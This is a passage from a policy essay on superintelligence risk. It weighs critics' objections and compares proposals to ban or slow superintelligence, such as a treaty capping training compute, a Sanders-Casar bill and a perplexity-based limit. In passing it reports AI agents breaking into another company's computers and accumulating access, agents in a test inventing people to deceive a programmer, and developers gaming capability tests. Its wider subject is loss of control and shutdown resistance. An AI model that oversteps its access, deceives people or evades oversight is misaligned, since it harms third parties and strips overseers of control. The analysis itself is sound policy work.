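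However, "AI as Normal Technology" leaves out military AI, although military advantage is one of the main reasons the United States and China are racing. Cars are also a favourable example, because a crash is easy to see and to blame on somebody. The paper concedes that regulators have done worse with social media, whose harms are hard to trace. The July attack was also hard to trace, and it harmed another company.

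"AI as Normal Technology" mainly proposes resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals and power companies would use AI to find flaws in their own systems, suppliers of synthetic DNA would screen their orders, and governments would set up early-warning systems and protect whistleblowers. The paper rejects nonproliferation, its term for limiting who may build or obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. It argues that such limits would be very hard to enforce and would leave everyone relying on a few companies' models and exposed to the same faults.

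Narayanan and Kapoor defended this view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their account of how AI affects jobs, but he thinks its unpredictable dangers may justify keeping some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay those dangers by a few months at most. They also note that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

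In their view, an intervention is more "extraordinary", and needs a stronger justification, the more it targets harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. This is a reasonable standard for misuse, where the wrongdoer is a criminal and the company only made the tool. It gives developers much less protection against intervention when the danger is loss of control. If a company's own agents break into somebody else's computers, the company is directly responsible. A law passed by Congress to prevent this wouldn't bypass normal lawmaking, and since July 2026 the harm is no longer entirely hypothetical.

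Resilience also depends on people being able to recover. If good backups reduce the damage a hospital suffers from each cyberattack by 90%, ten attacks do as much damage as one would without backups. No backup can reduce the damage from a permanent loss of control in this way, because nobody would be able to restore anything. Resilience can still make such a loss less likely by strengthening the targets an escaping system would attack, though several barriers protect little better than one if the same deception gets past them all.

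Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2025 essay that making powerful models widely available helps people defend themselves if AI is a normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if it isn't. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That works only if people see the danger early enough, which would be hard if progress came in large jumps.

"AI as Normal Technology" also objects to restrictions on moral grounds. It argues that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the people whom a superintelligence would endanger haven't agreed to the risk, and they can just as reasonably reject the developers' belief that it is small.

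Narayanan and Kapoor are almost as pessimistic as Tegmark on premise 5. In their May 2026 essay, they complain that the federal government hasn't acted even on measures both sides want, such as transparency and audits. Resilience would require more of the government than a simple restriction, because many agencies would have to spend money and work together for years.

### What they agree on with the authors of *AI 2027*

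In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. They define "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI is close. They also agree that if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, it won't be a normal technology at all.

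Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of premise 3. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that tests often miss misaligned behaviour, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both sides would keep today's systems from controlling data centres, nuclear weapons or companies. They also agree that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

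| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Their median dates are 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, because it needs long experience in the real world |
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Progress speeds up dramatically | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, may hold it back |
| Can other controls make up for poor alignment? | Only while the systems are fairly weak | They will help people manage AI as it spreads |
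| Will people still have work that AI can't do better? | Strong AGI could do virtually all of it | Yes, in many jobs for at least 50 years |

Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but they may have underestimated how fast invention would go. By November 2026, according to Mint, OpenAI had claimed in mathematical manuscripts to settle 377 open questions. Some of the claims may be wrong, and mathematics is only one field.

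They also all accepted that AI might still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029. A commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The test is useful because it measures how well AI performs everyday tasks rather than benchmarks.

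Narayanan has more recently been open that his view depends on whether AI starts to improve itself. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, he told a machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. In early September, the pair's list of their most important essays, *At a glance*, included a new one arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research, but none about the Hugging Face break-in.

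Later that month Narayanan commented on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads. He expects that even if AI takes over every task people can specify, they will still do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people places to check what AI is doing. He thinks people could lose that control if AI improved itself in a closed loop without them. He considers it more important and practical to regulate such a loop than to regulate superintelligence or computing power.

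This brings him closer to Tegmark than the word "normal" suggests. The 2025 essay argued mostly for regulating how people use AI, whereas a rule against closed-loop self-improvement would restrict what a company does inside its laboratory. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how close anyone is to such a loop.

### The charge of distraction

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance, job losses and the concentration of power matter far more than an AI catastrophe. Others complain that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from these problems and the people who cause them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made this complaint within days of the 2023 pause letter, arguing that the harm comes from people and companies that deploy automated systems.

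This charge is about priorities and does not dispute the five premises. It depends on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The two dangers may still compete for attention in legislatures, because committees have limited days for hearings.

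A person can consistently worry about both AI's present harms and superintelligence. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. *In Praise of the Typewriter*, an article in Common Dreams, objects to data centres' water use, job losses and the race for superintelligence.

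The critics are right that saying an AI "escaped" can make the result of a company's decisions look like a natural event. OpenAI chose to run its agents without some of the safeguards it had. But this is a reason to hold the developer responsible, which many people who fear superintelligence also want.

### The charge of self-interest

The standfirst of Samrat X and Sharma's *The men building AI want us to fear it* (2026) suggests that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have self-serving reasons for backing a slowdown, but adds that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and may hope for safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

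This is an objection to the people who give the warnings, not to the premises of their argument. It can still be a good reason to give their testimony less weight. Suppose a company would issue a warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real. Its warning would then be no evidence of danger. If it would warn 80% of the time when the danger was real but only 40% of the time when it wasn't, its warning would double the odds that the danger was real.

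Such suspicion mainly weakens the evidence for premise 1, such as Wang's announcement that superintelligence is arriving, because outsiders can't see the models he has in mind. It weakens premises 2 and 3 much less, because anyone can examine the arguments for them. Some of the people giving warnings also have little to gain. Hinton and Bengio don't sell frontier models, and Coxon gave up stock options when he left Anthropic. Admitting to the Hugging Face attack was also bad publicity for OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, it led to questions from Congress and a bill to ban superintelligence.

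The leaders may be both sincere and self-serving. Mint's columnist suggests that each of them believes only he can be trusted with so much power. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang wants the whole industry to leave its "default path", although he runs one of the laboratories following it.

People can question the sceptics' motives just as easily. The Substack writer oliviahelens writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. People may want that, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

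### The charge of speculation

The charge that people are merely imagining a catastrophe attacks the premises, particularly premise 2, as well as the factual conclusion. Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who lectures at Stanford, calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. He says the idea comes mainly from science fiction and compares the risk to that of aliens landing tomorrow. He doesn't think AI is weak, and has even argued that something like AGI may already exist.

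In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticize what they call "speculative non-fiction" about AGI. One of their examples is the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". He is an enthusiast, so their criticism applies to promises that superintelligence will cure most diseases as much as to predictions that it will kill everyone.

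People who hold this view are right that a vivid story isn't evidence. Adding details often makes a story more convincing, even though every added detail makes it less likely to come true. This criticism applies more to detailed accounts of how a superintelligence would exterminate humanity than to the general claim that people might fail to control one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may really be zero and further research could show this. For example, astronomers estimated in early 2025 that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement is likely to show that it is zero. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

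But astronomers kept measuring YR4 even though it might miss, and if the 2% chance of impact had not gone away, governments would have had good reason to prepare a deflection mission before anyone was certain. If a risk is speculative, it is worth spending money to find out whether it is real. Uncertainty doesn't make it safe to keep building AI in the meantime, especially when the danger, unlike an asteroid, comes closer only because people are building it.

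80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has ranked losing control of AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It says real events now support arguments that were once theoretical. This is partly true, since the Hugging Face agents gathered access much as Omohundro had predicted. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives historical cases for thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong, and its author offers them as proof that the worries aren't baseless fantasies. The cases make each danger more believable, but they don't show that a superintelligence would cause it.

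Nobody has yet seen an AI system defeat a determined attempt to shut it down, so anyone who is sure that a superintelligence would do so is speculating. Kaplan is also speculating when he treats the danger as about as likely as an alien landing, because nobody has tested a method of control on a system far more capable than people.

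## Proposals to prohibit or slow superintelligence

Proposals made in 2025 and 2026 to prohibit or slow superintelligence range from a worldwide prohibition with no end date to a two- or three-month wait before a new model may help build its successor.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched the best-known proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Government reported it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause, the statement sets no date and mentions no specific model.

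Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, along with people who seldom agree with one another. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry and Meghan, and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By July 2026 the statement's signature count had reached 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

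The signatories don't all want the same thing. Bengio wrote about what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to expect the prohibition could end. The actor Stephen Fry said superintelligence would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control, which suggests the prohibition should never end. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, interprets the proposal as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. Under that interpretation, someone would have to estimate that chance for every large training run.

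The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement's introduction describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement says "most" cognitive tasks. A machine that outperformed all humans on 60% of cognitive tasks would meet only the announcement's definition.

Critics of a prohibition often object that no law can define the threshold for superintelligence. This is a problem because a laboratory has to know before starting a training run whether it would be a crime. But legislators can limit something measurable instead, as they do with blood alcohol to prevent dangerous driving. That limit stops some people who would have driven safely and allows some who drive dangerously, but it is still useful. A limit on AI can be judged the same way, by how often it would prohibit safe training runs and how often it would allow dangerous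 ones.

The institute released an American poll with the statement. Of those polled, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll doesn't show that, because the 95% may include people who were undecided or who want regulation but still want superintelligence soon. The 64% figure supports his point better because it is a clear majority, though the poll was released by the organization running the campaign.

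### What would count as consensus

The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree. The simplest method would be to count opinions, and by that measure scientists are far from agreeing, since researchers in Grace's survey gave probabilities of catastrophe from 0% to 100%. Somebody would also have to decide whose opinions count. Researchers at AI companies know the most capable models best, but many own shares whose value depends on the answer.

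A panel could review the evidence instead, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. But to agree that development "will be done safely", scientists would have to judge the developer as well as the control method. They might agree that a method works when followed exactly, and still doubt that a particular company in a hurry would follow it that way.

They would also need evidence before anyone had built a superintelligence. A drug company can first try a new drug on a few volunteers, but evidence about superintelligence would have to come from weaker systems, together with a theory explaining why the results should carry over. If nobody found such a theory, the prohibition would become permanent, an outcome Fry would find more acceptable than Bengio would.

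Public buy-in is a separate test from scientific agreement. Even if scientists agreed that the chance of losing control was one in 1,000, that wouldn't settle whether to accept the risk in return for the benefits, so it makes sense to ask the people who would bear it. But a superintelligence built in California would also endanger people in India, and an American poll doesn't measure their views.

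### A treaty to limit computing power

The most detailed design for a prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted.

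These limits are so low that nobody could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they want to stop before that point. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

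A limit on computing power can't work for long by itself, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in about four years. After ten years, a model within the limit could match one that would have needed almost 60,000 times as many operations at the start. So they also want to ban research that makes general AI more capable. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without a ban, inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers.

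Critics who say such a treaty can't be verified worry about hidden training. The coalition would track chips from the few factories that make them, search for existing ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24. Someone who hid 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million, could reach 10^24 operations in about two weeks and 10^26 in about four years.

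Inspectors would probably miss some violations of the limit, but a secret project to overtake today's best models would need either many more chips or a lot of time. That makes verification more feasible than critics suggest, as long as the ban on research holds. Research is harder to check than chips because people can keep ideas in their heads. Scher and colleagues rely on the fact that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, and propose interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

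Other countries could refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates support their case for a worldwide agreement and are a serious objection to starting with a long pause in one country. They propose export controls against countries that stay out, then sanctions, then unspecified "other means" to disrupt a project to build superintelligence. If those means included force, the treaty itself could cause a war.

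The treaty would also concentrate power. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its governing council, and governments would monitor computers and scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That is a good reply if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, governments would use these powers for years against a danger that didn't yet exist. One possible condition for ending the halt is a single, globally monitored project to continue AI development, and whoever ran that project would also be extraordinarily powerful.

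Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt could last decades. It might end once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments had strong controls on misuse. These conditions are more concrete than the statement's, but they depend on alignment research making progress while the most capable models aren't advancing. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to rely on it being enough. They say governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, so they propose to build up to it, starting with transparency.

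### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would impose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on the most advanced AI.

Small differences in how the bill defines superintelligence could change which systems it covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, described systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably meet that description already. Three weeks later, the sponsors' announcement, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that "exceeds" human performance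 across "most domains". This is narrower, but it doesn't specify whether a system has to outperform an average person or the best one, which could shift the date when AI first meets the definition by years.

The bill would also ban any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This criterion is closer to the danger itself, but nobody can safely test for that capability by letting a system attempt it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people. On a literal reading, this would cover models already in use, since agents in the AISI test invented people to deceive a real programmer.

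According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before releasing a model.

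The end of the pause would depend on a government doing its work, and a president who disliked AI could extend the pause by not hiring anyone. A slow start would also weaken the pause, because if efficiency kept improving threefold each year, after about two years developers could stay under 10^25 operations and still match what would have taken 10^26 at the start.

A person who violated the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that a court action would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. These penalties address the problem that a company can't lose more than it is worth in a lawsuit, at least for managers who fear prison, but they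 would deter those managers only before the event. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence somebody built, which assumes that people could still destroy it.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Casar said others object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would instruct the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would start without one. Bills expire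 at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one in January.

Sanders had already proposed a less targeted limit on computing power in March. His U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Inspectors could easily enforce the moratorium because large building sites are hard to hide. But it would also stop data centres for ordinary services, while companies could keep training new models in existing ones.

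### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow AI development but not stop it. On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law and wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarizes the principles. Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build more capable ones, and meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

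Amodei wants the law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. In thezvi, Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company that set out to evade them. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework written to satisfy California's law and another that it actually follows.

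The waiting period is the newest idea. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei would let regulators extend the period, and he compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. It avoids having to define superintelligence because it applies to every new frontier model. But it may slow development less than it seems to, since companies could keep working with the last model that had finished its wait.

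Suppose each model halves the time needed to build the next. The present model needs 120 days to build model 1, which would need 60 days to build model 2, and so on. The table shows how many days each new model takes to build.

| Model | Without a wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 60 | 105 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | 15 | 45 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 22.5 |
| Total | 236 | 383 |

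With the wait, model 2 takes 105 days because the present model does three-quarters of the work in 90 days and model 1 finishes the rest in 15. The wait prevents the extreme speeds in the middle column, but by model 6 the overseers have only about three weeks between models. If the law also stopped all work on a successor during each wait, the six models would take 686 days.

Training runs today take too long for such short gaps, and a regulator could use Amodei's safety thresholds to stop the sequence. Still, the example supports the view of Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". A waiting period gives people time to test a new model but doesn't ensure that their tests will be good enough.

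Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models one at a time can't work while nobody knows how to determine what a model might do, and that companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their objection applies equally to the charters in the Sanders-Casar bill. It is strongest for irreversible dangers, since a flawed test can still catch many ordinary faults, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

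Others doubt that Anthropic is sincere. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of the essay but said the only federal bill the company had backed, an October draft, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophe. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. People can check this in 2027, when Congress has real bills to consider.

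### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, beginning with good ways to monitor its models. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future.

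In a post quoted in full by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. One such detail is whether people count as more capable when they use better AI. If they do, each improvement in AI would raise the limit on AI, and the limit would restrict very little.

OpenAI wants to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A developer gives the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 for four tokens. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln p:

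(0.105 + 0.693 + 0.693 + 2.303) / 4 = 0.95.

Raising e to this power gives a perplexity of about 2.6. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.6 equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower perplexity. For example, if it assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.15 to the same tokens, its log-perplexity would be 0.74 and its perplexity 2.1.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures come mostly from OpenAI's internal code. Microsoft then tested its own model on the same data, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

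| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning |
| 0.819 | 2.27 | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, similar to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | The OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | A future model from which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

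The small differences add up. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the correct text about ten billion times (e^23) the probability that a model at 0.99 does.

One large advantage of limiting perplexity rather than computing power is that perplexity also reflects better algorithms. Threefold yearly gains in efficiency would gradually make a limit of 10^25 operations ineffective, but not a perplexity limit of 0.70. A perplexity limit also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research. Developers can usually estimate a model's perplexity from smaller training runs, so they could stop before building a model that crosses the limit.

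But perplexity measures only the gains from pretraining. Pachocki admits that letting a model reason in writing makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, had similar scores, so a limit based on perplexity would have missed almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Even the connection with mathematics is only a correlation, since the models were improving in many ways at once.

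A score also doesn't indicate what a model will be able to do. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki himself doesn't know what to expect at 0.70. Pachocki adds that no model can reach zero because some of the text is inherently unpredictable, and that smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the unknown minimum. Perplexity doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people either, which OpenAI's proposal requires. People are bad at predicting tokens, and models much weaker than today's already beat them at it.

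Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Microsoft's figure is comparable only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI let it use the test data. A shared limit would also give companies a reason to do badly on the test. Companies normally want a low score, but a company close to the limit could keep its score up by leaving certain kinds of code out of its training data. Regulators would need to choose the test text secretly and vary it.

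Perplexity therefore seems useful as an alarm, alongside tests of what finished models can do, but it seems a poor definition of danger. Pachocki sensibly proposes combining it with other measurements, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also didn't specify the safety milestone that would let companies go further, or who would verify it. His one example of a milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

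### What happens if nobody decides

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Treaty of Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations, or banned research | A coalition led by the United States and China | The coalition decides that conditions are safe |
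| Sanders-Casar ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | A new federal department | Nothing |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Training with at least 10^25 operations | The same department | The department is staffed and has set rules |
| Amodei's waiting period | Each new frontier model | Regulators | 60 to 90 days pass, unless regulators extend it |
| OpenAI's limits | Reaching a capability threshold | Not specified | The developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient |

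The proposals differ most in what happens when experts disagree or officials do nothing. Under the Statement, the treaty and the Sanders-Casar pause, the restriction stays in place. Amodei's waiting period runs out, so a regulator who was unsure would have to act to delay a model further. OpenAI's limits would hold until a developer produced evidence, but they would probably not last long if developers judged that evidence themselves.

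Leaving a restriction in place is safer if superintelligence is the main danger, but it also delays any benefits. Amodei, who first went into biology hoping to find treatments for major diseases, includes "great benefits" among his reasons for rejecting a pause. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence prevented half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very optimistic assumption, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Losing control might kill all eight billion people, so a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the probability of that outcome by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million ÷ 8 billion). A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by nearly four points.

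Nobody can measure such reductions in risk, so this calculation can't settle whether to delay, but it shows that the argument about lives can support either delaying superintelligence or proceeding with it. If ten years of research would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, the delay would easily be worth it. If the research made no difference, 300 million people would die because of the delay and the risk would be no lower. The calculation leaves out future generations. Including them would favour caution, because they would lose little if superintelligence came late but would never exist if humanity died out.

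It also assumes that only superintelligence can save these lives. The Statement's supporters want companies to build controllable tools for medicine instead, and Scher and colleagues would allow narrow systems. If those tools could deliver half of the medical benefit, delay would lead to half as many deaths. But the treaty's limit on general models would probably also slow some medical research, because scientists increasingly use such models.

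### Facts and acceptable risk

In their 2025 debate, Tegmark and Ball disagreed mostly about facts. Tegmark put the danger at over 90% and Ball put it at about 0.01%. If Ball accepted Tegmark's estimate, he could hardly oppose strict rules.

Their sharpest exchange was about Tegmark's demand that companies show a system is safe before they launch it. If Ball is right that companies couldn't show this, Tegmark's rule would amount to a ban. Ball considers that a reason not to adopt the rule, while Tegmark thinks a system shouldn't be launched if nobody can show it is safe. More facts wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about who should bear the consequences of not knowing whether a system is safe.

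Tegmark has the better case for systems whose mistakes would be irreversible and would harm people who never agreed to the risk. Ball's objection is stronger against rules that cover far more than those systems. A requirement to show that every new chatbot is harmless would block a lot of useful software and prevent few disasters.

Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and they cite Amodei's own estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization. Amodei still rejects the pause. He may be more willing to accept risk, or he may believe that careful companies will reduce it and that a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. His answer would show whether the dispute is about the feasibility of such a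 pause or about how much danger the benefits of AI justify.

He has answered part of this question. In February 2026 he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. These promises depend on something that hasn't happened, so they commit the two leaders to little. But they suggest that both leaders care more about whether a worldwide limit can be verified than their public opposition to a pause implies.

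Judging who holds too much power involves both facts and values. Historians and lawyers can study how often governments abuse emergency powers, and engineers can design inspections that reveal less about a company's work. None of them can determine how much research freedom people should give up to make a loss of control less likely. Altman says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. If a company launched a superintelligence before then, it would make that decision for everyone, whereas people who had decided to wait could still change their minds.
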